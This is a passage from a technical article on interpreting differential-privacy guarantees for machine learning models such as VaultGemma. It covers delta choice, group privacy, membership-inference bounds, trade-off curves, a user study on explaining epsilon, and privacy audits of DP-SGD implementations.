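The dataset would then have 517,989/(5.4 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 9.6 billion sequences, and 1/n would be 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁰ (calculation). Dividing the 13 trillion training tokens by 1,024 gives a cruder estimate of 12.7 billion sequences and a 1/n of 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹. On either estimate, VaultGemma's δ is slightly above 1/n rather than well below it. With this δ, the definition alone would allow a procedure that published about one training sequence word for word.

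### Why Gaussian noise fails gradually

DP-SGD fails differently from that procedure. *How to DP-fy ML* distinguishes a catastrophic failure, which reveals a record outright, from a graceful one, in which the privacy loss exceeds ε but a somewhat larger bound still holds. Gaussian noise fails only gracefully. It has a finite ε for every δ above zero, however small.

In VaultGemma's training, one round produces a loss above 2 when the sequence is in the batch and the noise along its gradient exceeds about 6.4 standard deviations. Even then, the loss is usually only a little above 2. Replacing 2 with 2.5 in the steps above gives a total δ of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, a tenth of the reported value (calculation).

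So a δ of 1/n is much less alarming for DP-SGD than for an unknown procedure. But a reader who sees only the pair (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) can't tell which case applies, which is a good reason to publish σ, q and T as well.

### The price of a smaller delta

A common convention is δ = n^(−1.1). This is smaller than 1/n by a factor of n^0.1, which is only 3 for the 60,000 digits and 10 for VaultGemma's sequences. Dwork and Roth ask for a much smaller δ, below the inverse of any polynomial in the size of the database. Cryptographers work with failure probabilities such as 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

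For the digit run, the earlier formula ε ≈ c + 2√(c · ln(1/δ)), with c = 0.0322, gives ε for each choice of δ.

| δ | Records exposed on average by the all-or-nothing procedure | ε of the digit run (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.22 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| n^(−1.1) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 1.28 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.76 |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3.4 |

Dividing δ by 100,000 raises ε by only 40%, because ε grows with the square root of ln(1/δ). Even a δ as small as those used in cryptography multiplies ε by less than three. A developer who wants such a δ needs an RDP accountant, because rounding errors make numerical accountants unreliable at that size.

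Choosing a smaller δ can increase ε more when σ is low. For VaultGemma, n^(−1.1) is about 10⁻¹¹, so following the convention would have raised the reported ε from 2.0 to about 2.5.

Values of ε at different δ are therefore not comparable, and a rule of thumb for converting them can even rank them in the wrong order. At ε = 0.3, one round of VaultGemma's training needs a δ of about 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹. This adds up to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ over the run, and the other rounds' small losses raise it to roughly 5 × 10⁻⁶. VaultGemma's ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is therefore below 0.3.

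| δ | Digit run | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.95 | below 0.3 (calculation) |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 1.5 (calculation, normal approximation) | 2.0 |

VaultGemma looks far more private than the digit model in the first row but less private in the second. Its low sampling rate almost always keeps the privacy loss tiny, but with so little noise, a rare round can reveal a lot. In the digit run, the loss builds up steadily over many rounds and has a much thinner tail. Anyone comparing two models should recompute ε for both at the same δ and check that the protected units match, since an image and a text sequence are different units.

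### What one sequence contains

VaultGemma's protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, formed during data preparation. The pipeline splits long documents and packs short ones together, so a sequence may hold three forum posts by strangers or a few pages of one person's memoir. Google chose this length to save computation, which left room for larger batches, but the choice also determined how much text the guarantee protects.

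Other models protect sequences of different lengths. *How to DP-fy ML* cites a BERT model with ε = 5.36 for 128 tokens and a T5 model with ε = 6.06 for 626 tokens. Someone whose writing fills ten of VaultGemma's sequences would fill 80 sequences of 128 tokens, assuming the tokens are the same size. The protected unit can also be a period of time. Facebook used ε = 2 for one day of a user's movements, and Microsoft has described ε = 4 for everything a user contributes in six months.

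In Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence. This fairly describes typical behaviour but is stronger than the guarantee, since ε = 2 still allows an outcome to become e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. They also say that the model can still learn facts that occur in many sequences, and that a user-level unit would be better wherever data can be matched to users.

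Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles, with 512-token sequences as the protected unit. For articles on AI topics that were new to the model, 32.9% of its generated claims were correct before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the figure was 37.7% without noise, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. In their tests, the model learned a fact under private training only if the fact recurred several times.

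### Ten sequences by the same author

Applying the inequality once per record, as earlier for a person with 16 examples, extends a guarantee to a whole group. For k records this rule, known as group privacy, gives

ε_k = kε, δ_k = δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For VaultGemma this gives the following values (calculation).

| Sequences from one person | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
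| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

For thirteen sequences, roughly 10,000 words of English, the formula gives no guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* uses a simpler version, δ_k = k · e^(kε) · δ, which is also valid but gives a δ_k of 0.53 instead of 0.008 for ten sequences.

Both versions must hold for every procedure that satisfies (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰), including ones that get much worse as a group grows. An accountant that uses the actual training settings can do far better. If j of an author's ten sequences are in the same batch, they shift the sum by at most j clipping norms, and j is usually 0 or 1. The calculation for one author, with q = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, runs as follows:

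1. The chance p_j that a batch contains exactly j of the ten sequences is 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ for one, 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ for two and 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ for three.
2. In the worst case, a noisy sum of z is R = Σ p_j · e^((2jz − j²)/(2σ²)) times as likely with the author's text as without it.
3. At z = 5.5, R is about 4,500, so the loss is ln R ≈ 8.4.
4. The δ for losses above 8.4 adds up to about 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ over 100,000 rounds. The smaller losses from other rounds roughly double it, to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

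The estimated ε is about 8.4 at the original δ, instead of 20 at a δ of 0.008. This is an approximation, not a proven bound, but a PLD accountant could compute the exact value from the same mixture. An ε of 8.4 is still a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 2, and many people have written more than ten sequences' worth of public text.

### Duplicated text

Repeated text weakens the guarantee in the same way as a prolific author's many sequences. Google sampled documents from its sources according to quality, and one document could enter the training data up to seven times. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues state that the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. A one-sequence document that appears seven times therefore has the guarantee in the table's fourth row. Copies that already existed on different websites add to the seven.

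Google tested memorisation by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no matches, even allowing for small differences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2, a larger non-private model with a similar training recipe, completed 10.9%.

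These results don't contradict the guarantee. Diwan and colleagues could not count the copies in VaultGemma's training data because they had no access to it, but under group privacy, five copies of a sequence would raise ε to 10, which would allow an outcome to be 22,000 times as likely. Removing duplicates before training is worth doing even with DP-SGD, because it lowers k for the text that most needs protection.

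### The runs before the final run

VaultGemma's ε covers one training run. To plan that run, Google trained many smaller models, with seven learning rates for every combination of model size and noise level, and five training lengths. The resulting formulas predicted the final loss to within 1%. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues do not give an ε for these experiments. If the experiments used the same text as the final run, the final run's settings depend on that text in a way that its ε does not cover.

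A learning rate is a single number, but it can reveal a little about the data used to tune it. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, constructed an example with a simple classifier and 40 data points. Adding eight outliers changed which value of one setting gave the best accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data, even if the developer had then trained the final model with noise. Developers often tune without privacy and then train once with it.

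If a developer runs a fixed number m of trials, each with guarantee ε, and publishes the best model, the total privacy loss can be as high as mε. Papernot and Steinke prove that this happens for some procedures. The total is much lower if the number of trials K is random and secret. Liu and Talwar showed that drawing K from a geometric distribution limits the total to 3ε when δ = 0. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a logarithmic distribution, whatever the average number of trials.

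They also derived a version for Rényi differential privacy, which suits DP-SGD. With the logarithmic distribution, the tuned model satisfies

RDP_tuned(α) = RDP(α) + (1 − 1/β) · RDP(β) + ln(1/γ)/β + ln(E[K])/(α − 1),

where β can be any order from 1 upwards and γ sets the average number of trials, E[K] = (1/γ − 1)/ln(1/γ). Applied to the digit run at δ = 10⁻⁵, the calculation is:

1. For an average of ten trials, γ ≈ 0.027 and ln(1/γ) ≈ 3.6.
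2. One trial has an RDP of 0.0322α. The two middle terms are smallest near β = 10.6, where they add up to 0.65.
3. Converting to ε adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), so ε ≈ 0.0322α + 0.65 + (2.3 + 11.5)/(α − 1).
4. This is smallest near α = 22, where ε ≈ 2.0.

| Trials | ε, fixed number (calculation) | ε, random number with this average (calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | – |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 15.4 | 2.4 |

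The method has practical drawbacks. The developer must pick each trial's settings at random from a list fixed in advance, so later trials cannot build on earlier ones, and can publish only the best model. The number of trials is also random, and when it averages ten, there is a 27% chance of running only one (calculation). Comparing the models on the training data increases the privacy loss, which the developer can avoid by using separate data.

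An increase from 1.25 to 2.0 is still substantial. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, reduce the increase by tuning on a random subset of the data and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. To save computation, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, find learning rates on small models that carry over to larger ones. The small runs still use up privacy budget if they train on the protected data, but a developer who can run them on public text avoids this.

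### Other uses of the data

Like training and tuning, building a tokenizer uses data. VaultGemma uses the tokenizer of earlier Gemma models, whose vocabulary of about 256,000 entries Google built without differential privacy. If an unusual name was frequent enough to get its own entry, it would be visible in the vocabulary whatever the value of ε. *How to DP-fy ML* recommends that developers state which uses of the data a guarantee covers, along with the protected unit, the type of neighbouring datasets, the accountant and any assumption that the real training did not meet.

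The guarantee also covers only the pretraining data. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient records without adding noise, those records have no formal protection, because the noise added during pretraining does not limit their influence on the model. Privately fine-tuning an ordinary model protects the new records, but the model may already have memorised personal details from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove them.

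## A membership test on one person: what small and large epsilon mean

An ε limits how well an attacker can find out whether the training data included a particular person. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one disease, so being in the data reveals a diagnosis. An attacker wants to know whether X's record is in the data. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so we assume the attacker knows X's record, every other record and all the training settings, but not whether X's record was included. The unit of privacy is one record, and X has at most one in the data.

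### Two error rates

The attacker examines the model and says yes or no. Any method of deciding amounts to choosing a set S of outcomes that lead to a yes. Let D be the dataset with X's record and D′ the dataset without it. Two probabilities describe the method:

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance of a yes when training used X's record, Pr(M(D) ∈ S).
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance of a yes when it did not, Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

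The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outcomes, so it covers S:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

It also covers the outcomes that lead to a no, with the two datasets swapped. That gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ, or

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ).

The first limit matters when the attacker rarely says yes, and the second when the attacker often does. Kulynych and Honkela (2026) define privacy directly by such error rates in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

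If a fair coin decides whether the hospital includes X's record, the attacker's accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. With δ = 0, the highest possible accuracy is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which occurs where the two limits meet, at FPR = 1/(1 + e^ε) and TPR = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). A δ of 10⁻⁵ raises this maximum by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

### How far a suspicion can rise

Few attackers start from even odds. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees outcome o multiplies the prior odds that X is in the data by the ratio of the outcome's probabilities under D and D′. The logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss, so

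posterior odds = prior odds × e^loss(o).

With δ = 0, the loss always lies between −ε and ε, so the odds can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^ε. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, they can rise to 2.72/99 ≈ 0.0275, or a probability of 2.7%.

| ε (δ near zero) | Best accuracy at even odds | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
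| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

The values in the table are all calculated. At ε = 0.1 the attacker learns almost nothing. At ε = 1 an attacker with a weak suspicion still has only a weak one, but an attacker who starts at even odds can become fairly confident. At ε = 8 the guarantee allows either attacker to become nearly certain.

A developer can also choose ε by setting a limit on how strongly an attacker can come to suspect that a person's data was used in training. If the attacker's initial suspicion is 1%, keeping it from rising above 5% requires e^ε ≤ (5/95)/(1/99) ≈ 5.2, so ε can be at most 1.65 (calculation).

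When δ is positive, the limit on the odds needs a correction. For an attacker who has said yes, dividing the first limit by the FPR gives

posterior odds ≤ prior odds × (e^ε + δ/FPR).

The extra term is negligible when the FPR is far above δ, but an attacker with a very low FPR can exceed the simple limit.

### What a single pair leaves out

The table gives the most that a procedure with a given ε can leak, and DP-SGD usually leaks much less. Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ ≈ 1.67, where μ is the distance between the means of the two unit-variance normal distributions that the attacker must tell apart. The most accurate test puts a threshold halfway between the means and is right with probability Φ(μ/2) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 80%, far below the table's 99.97%.

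*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) proves that this formula also describes a form of DP-SGD. For that form, the membership test's best accuracy approaches Φ(μ/2) as the number of batches grows, using the μ of Bu and colleagues. The next table applies the formula to two earlier runs. VaultGemma's μ of about 0.06 relies on the estimated sampling rate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵.

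| Training run | Reported pair | Best accuracy the pair allows | Best accuracy from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, μ = 1.67 | (8, 10⁻⁵) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Digit run, μ = 0.25 | (0.95, 10⁻⁵) | 72% | 55% |
| VaultGemma, μ ≈ 0.06 | (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 88% | 51% |

These figures are also calculated. The older ε of 1.26 would have given 78% for the digit run, so better accounting removes only part of the gap.

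The rest of the gap arises because each (ε, δ) pair is exact for only one attacker, who says yes if and only if the privacy loss exceeds ε. In the digit run, with ε = 0.94, that attacker has a TPR of about 0.018% and an FPR of about 0.0065%. With μ = 1.67 and ε = 8, the TPR is about 0.0036% and the FPR about one in 100 million (calculations). An ε at a tiny δ therefore describes an attacker who misses nearly everyone but is almost never wrong about the few people detected. It is little help in judging an attacker who tries to be right as often as possible.

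### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve covers all these attackers at once. For every false-positive rate a, it gives f(a), the lowest rate of misses that any attack can achieve. The highest TPR is then 1 − f(a), so a lower curve means less privacy. If the output reveals nothing, f(a) = 1 − a, because an attacker can only guess at random.

A single pair (ε, δ) guarantees only a curve made of straight lines, which follow from the two limits on the TPR:

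f(a) = max(0, 1 − δ − e^ε · a, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)).

Gaussian noise has a smooth curve:

f(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Every pair on a run's privacy curve excludes some combinations of error rates, and the trade-off curve is the boundary of what remains. The privacy curve and the trade-off curve therefore contain the same information, and software can convert one into the other.

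| False-positive rate | Highest TPR, digit run | Highest TPR, μ = 1.67 | Highest TPR from (8, 10⁻⁵) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.027% | 2.0% | 30% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 25% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 15% | 65% | 99.97% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 99.98% |

The last two columns describe the same noise, and all values are calculated. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker can detect at most a quarter of the people in the data, but a reader who knows only the (epsilon, delta) pair can't rule out that the attacker detects nearly all of them.

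In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in a published image classifier. Its developers trained it on CIFAR-10 with σ = 9.4, q ≈ 0.33 and T = 2,000, and reported ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At a 10% false-positive rate, the exact curve limits the true-positive rate to 61%, while the (ε, δ) pair allows 99.95%.

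### Guessing an attribute or rebuilding a record

Membership is often not what an attacker wants. The attacker may already know that X is in the data and want X's diagnosis, or may want to rebuild X's whole record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, bound all of these with one formula. They compare the attack's success with its baseline, which is the best chance of success without seeing the model:

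success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

For reconstruction, the proof goes as follows:

1. Fix one possible record z. The attack succeeds on z for some set of outcomes. By the definition of f, the chance of such an outcome after training with z is at most 1 − f(p), where p is its chance after training without z.
2. Average over every z that the attacker considers possible, weighted by how likely it is. The function 1 − f bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average of p.
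3. A model trained without z contains no information about z. A guess based on it is therefore right no more often than the best guess without any model, so the average of p is at most the baseline.

The table of true-positive rates also bounds an attacker's chance of guessing X's record, if the first column is read as the baseline chance. For a baseline of 1 in 10,000, the digit run raises the chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000, and noise with μ = 1.67 raises it to at most 2%. The pair (8, 10⁻⁵) alone limits it only to 30%.

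At a baseline of 50%, the limit for μ = 1.67 is 95%, well above the 80% for membership. The halfway test can reach this limit if μ describes add/remove neighbours, because replacing a record can shift the noisy sum twice as far as adding or removing one. The test is then right with probability Φ(μ) ≈ 95% (calculation).

Kulynych and colleagues also show that, whatever the baseline, an attack's success rate can exceed it by at most the run's δ at ε = 0. An ordinary privacy accountant can compute this δ, which is about 10 percentage points for the digit run and 60 for μ = 1.67 (calculations).

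The choice of formula can change how much noise a developer adds. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and limited a reconstruction attack's gain to 15 percentage points. Their bound required about 20% less noise than an earlier one based on Rényi differential privacy, and accuracy rose from 52% to 70%. For the state-level results of the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the upper limit on an attacker's gain is more than 99 points under the usual formula for ε, 73 under the Rényi-based analysis, and 52 under the new bound.

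A developer who uses a specific baseline has to justify it. In medical data, a stranger might guess a patient's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, while a journalist might know the patient's age, habits and home town. Using the stranger's baseline would understate the risk from the journalist. Kulynych and colleagues warn that organisations could choose a baseline that makes a weak guarantee look strong.

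### Publishing μ, the whole curve or ε

Gomez and colleagues propose μ as the main number to report for private machine learning. They want a short summary that ranks procedures correctly by privacy and describes common ones accurately. Values of ε computed at different δ don't reliably rank procedures. With Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ corresponds to μ = 1.26, and ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31, so the run with the larger ε is more private at every false-positive rate.

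To get their μ, a numerical accountant computes the trade-off curve, and the program then finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never lies above it. This avoids relying on the central limit theorem, which can understate the leakage. The program can also measure how much the summary overstates the leakage, as the distance the exact curve would have to move down and to the left to reach the summary's curve. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the distance was 0.1 percentage points for μ and 21.7 for the pair (ε, δ). A distance below one point means that the summary overstates the attacker's greatest advantage, TPR − FPR, by at most two points. Gomez and colleagues found that the distance stays below one point for runs with σ ≥ 2 and at least 400 steps.

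VaultGemma, with σ = 0.61, is outside that range, and a single μ describes it poorly. A Gaussian curve that allows for the reported pair (2, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) needs a μ of at least 0.33, five times the 0.06 that fits typical outcomes. Using 0.33 would put the best accuracy of a membership test at 57% instead of 51% (calculation). The whole curve is a better report for such a run, and Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing it, or the tightest other guarantee available, when μ fits badly. A procedure with only one known pair (ε, δ) may have no finite μ, because the pair does not rule out a complete exposure with probability δ.

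One reason to keep ε is that it serves as a common scale. An expert interviewed about a privacy label for *We Need a Standard* (2025) calls epsilon "a Rosetta Stone" between different kinds of differential privacy. Existing advice and past releases also use ε, and few readers know whether a μ of 0.5 is large. To convert advice written for ε with δ = 0, Kulynych and Honkela recommend μ ≈ ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or μ ≈ ε/3 where rare events do not matter. Under the cautious rule, a target of ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2, slightly stricter than the digit run's 0.25.

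Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, keep the scale but change how to calculate the number. They choose a false-positive rate, find the highest TPR that the original guarantee allows there, and report the ε that would allow the same TPR with δ = 0:

equivalent ε = max( ln(TPR/FPR), ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) ).

At a 1% false-positive rate, the equivalent ε is ln(25.5) ≈ 3.2 for the noise with μ = 1.67 and 0.65 for the digit run. At a 10% rate, these values fall to 1.9 and 0.42 (calculations).

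The method gives much smaller values of ε for the 2020 Census. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 for its redistricting data, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Terada and colleagues traced this figure to the sum of two rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. Adding the two ρ values first and converting the total to ε once gives 17.44. The total ρ of 2.63 has an equivalent ε of 4.25 at a 1% false-positive rate, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. Each of these values describes a single point on the curve, so the release does not satisfy ε = 2.94 in general, and such values should not be added up over several releases.

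Terada and colleagues also show that μ can mislead. They compare Laplace and Gaussian noise with the same variance, added to a number that one record can change by 1.

| Measure | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 (δ = 0) | 4.49 (δ = 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Smallest valid μ | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Highest TPR at a 50% FPR | 82% | 76% |

The Laplace noise looks far more private when measured by ε, but the Gaussian noise does when measured by μ. Their trade-off curves cross, so each is better against some attackers and no single number can rank them correctly for everyone. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which also analyses the Census, likewise says it is a mistake to believe that one number must summarise the guarantee.

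For DP-SGD with a lot of noise and many steps, μ is the more informative single number. A developer loses nothing by publishing σ, q, T and the sampling method along with ε and δ, since readers can then compute μ or the whole curve themselves.

### Which values count as acceptable

Early advice favoured very small values of epsilon. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) cites a recommendation of 0.01, 0.1 or in some cases ln 2 or ln 3, and objects that even ln 3 (about 1.1) gives too little privacy. If an outcome is certain with a person's record and has a one-third chance without it, an attacker who starts at even odds and sees that outcome can be 75% sure that the record is in the data.

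Machine learning practitioners now use larger values of ε. *How to DP-fy ML* sorts ε into three tiers. The formal guarantee is strong when ε is at most 1, reasonable when it is above 1 and up to 10, and weak or absent when it is above 10. The digit run falls into the first tier, VaultGemma into the second, and the Census figure of 19.61 into the third.

Critics of the middle tier can point to the first table, where an ε of 8 lets an attacker be right 99.97% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues likewise note that ε ≈ 10 in theory permits more than 99% accuracy in guessing an attribute, but they also cite experiments in which an ε above 10 still prevented practical reconstruction attacks. In their view, the problem is the loose conversion from ε to risk, and the noise itself may protect people well. That defence works only if someone computes the curve. When a single-digit ε comes from an unknown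 procedure, without σ, q and T, it is still reasonable to interpret it as the critics do.

Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, doubt that any universal threshold makes sense, because a suitable ε depends on the query and the data. The unit of privacy also matters, but the tiers take no account of whether ε = 2 protects one text sequence or everything a person has written.

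In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess claims about privacy. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible, which no positive ε can guarantee. According to Terada and colleagues, NIST recognises that a single (ε, δ) pair with a tiny δ can greatly overstate an attacker's power, and that full privacy curves are harder to interpret and compare.

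Organisations could also choose epsilon more consistently if they knew what values others had chosen. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in 2019, and Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) have taken up the idea.

### What people understand when they see the odds

Experts can read a curve, but the people whose data a model uses usually see a sentence or two. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to explain ε to them in an online experiment with 963 US adults.

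Participants imagined that their company was asking its staff whether they felt supported by their manager. They wanted to answer no but feared retaliation. The manager knew that everyone else would answer yes, and would receive only the number of no answers, with Laplace noise added. Each participant saw one of three explanations:

- a text that gave the odds that the manager would believe they had answered no
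- the same text with a grid of icons that showed the odds
- ten sample reports, five for each choice the participant could make

The researchers combined these with four values of ε and an optional or mandatory survey, making 24 versions. One control group read about a survey without privacy protection. Another read an existing description of differential privacy that did not mention the strength of the protection.

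The manager's best guess is "no" whenever the noisy count exceeds one half. If the employee answers no, the noisy count exceeds one half with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2)/2, which is 82% for ε = 2. Participants saw the rounded numbers in the second and third columns.

| ε | Reports out of 100 that suggest a no, if the employee stays out | The same, if the employee answers no | Highest accuracy for any procedure with this ε (calculation) |
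|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

These odds are for one noisy count. Another procedure with the same ε can leak more, as the last column shows, so anyone using this explanation for a trained model should recalculate the odds, from the trade-off curve if possible.

Two true-or-false questions tested understanding. One asked whether the manager was more than twice as likely to suspect a no if the employee gave that answer. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high with the text as with the sample reports (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 6.5), and 7.6 times as high with the text and icons (5.3 to 10.8). The icon group even did better than the group without privacy protection (odds ratio 2.4, 1.4 to 4.1), whose situation involved no probabilities.

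People who saw the text or the icons did not feel they understood the protection better than those who read the existing description, but they were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide, with odds ratios of 1.8 for the text and 1.7 for the icons.

Participants were also less willing to share their answer when the guarantee was weaker. Each increase of 1 in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81 (0.74 to 0.89). From ε = 0.1 to ε = 4, the odds fell by more than half (calculation).

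People understood the sample reports worst, yet the odds of sharing were almost four times as high (2.1 to 6.6) as with the existing description. An organisation that judged explanations by how many people agreed to share would have chosen the least informative one.

The participants were younger and better educated than the US population, and they made a hypothetical decision in a single scenario, so the large differences in understanding probably apply more widely than the exact odds ratios. The experiment used δ = 0 and a single release, so it did not test whether people can understand a guarantee that covers thousands of training steps and allows for rare exceptions.

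## Audits of trained models: measured leakage against computed epsilon

In 2022 Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Their code trained an MNIST digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy and reported ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵, far better than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the claim by attacking the trained models in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They trained 100,000 models on the MNIST images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabelled digit. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra digit if its loss on that digit was below 2.64.

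The attack gave a positive result for 4,922 of the models trained on the digit and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.23. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰. They needed so many models only to establish a bound this high. Rejecting 0.21 with 99% confidence would have taken about 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor.

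The cause was a scaling error. The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, so each image's error signal was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest checking that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the model much less accurate.

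The true ε was probably far above 2.79. The run's settings gave each iteration a ρ of 10⁻⁵. Noise 4,096 times too small multiplies ρ by 4,096², or about 16.8 million, so a single iteration has ρ ≈ 168. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that noise guarantees only ε ≈ 168 + 2√(168 × 11.51) ≈ 256 (calculation). The attack showed that the claim was false, but it measured only a small part of the leakage this noise allows.

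### From error counts to a lower bound

A privacy audit is an attack that a researcher runs on purpose to obtain a lower bound on the true ε. It uses the limit on a membership test's true- and false-positive rates (TPR and FPR) in reverse:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

A second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), covers attacks with few false negatives, and the auditor uses the larger of the two bounds. If it exceeds the claimed ε, the claim is false. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* also describes how an auditor can fix ε and look for a δ larger than the one claimed.

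The auditor usually compares models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on the same dataset plus one planted example, called a canary. Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 mislabelled test images, each with a checkerboard pattern in one corner, and kept the one that gave the strongest attack. They used another 2,000 models to choose the loss threshold. They then discarded all these models and trained new ones for the measurement, because a threshold that works best on one set of models may do so partly by chance.

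Auditors must also account for sampling error in the measured rates. If an attack identifies only one example as training data, and is correct, its measured FPR is zero, which would imply that ε is infinite. Auditors therefore replace the TPR with a lower confidence limit and the FPR with an upper one, usually computed by the Clopper–Pearson method.

Suppose an auditor trains 200 models with a canary and 200 without it, and the attack says yes for 60 and 10 of them, respectively. The calculation, with δ = 10⁻⁵, is:

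1. The measured rates are 30% and 5%, which would give ε ≈ ln 6 ≈ 1.79.
2. With 95% confidence, the TPR is at least 23.7% and the FPR is at most 9.0%.
3. The audit certifies ε ≥ ln(0.237/0.090) ≈ 0.97.

With 2,000 models on each side and the same measured rates, the certified value would rise to about 1.53.

The number of models also limits the lower bound on epsilon that even a perfect attack can establish. If an attack makes no errors on k models of each kind, each true error rate could still be as high as about 3.69/k, so the lower bound is about ln(k/3.69).

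| Models of each kind | Largest ε that an audit can certify (calculation) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

### Using the shape of the noise

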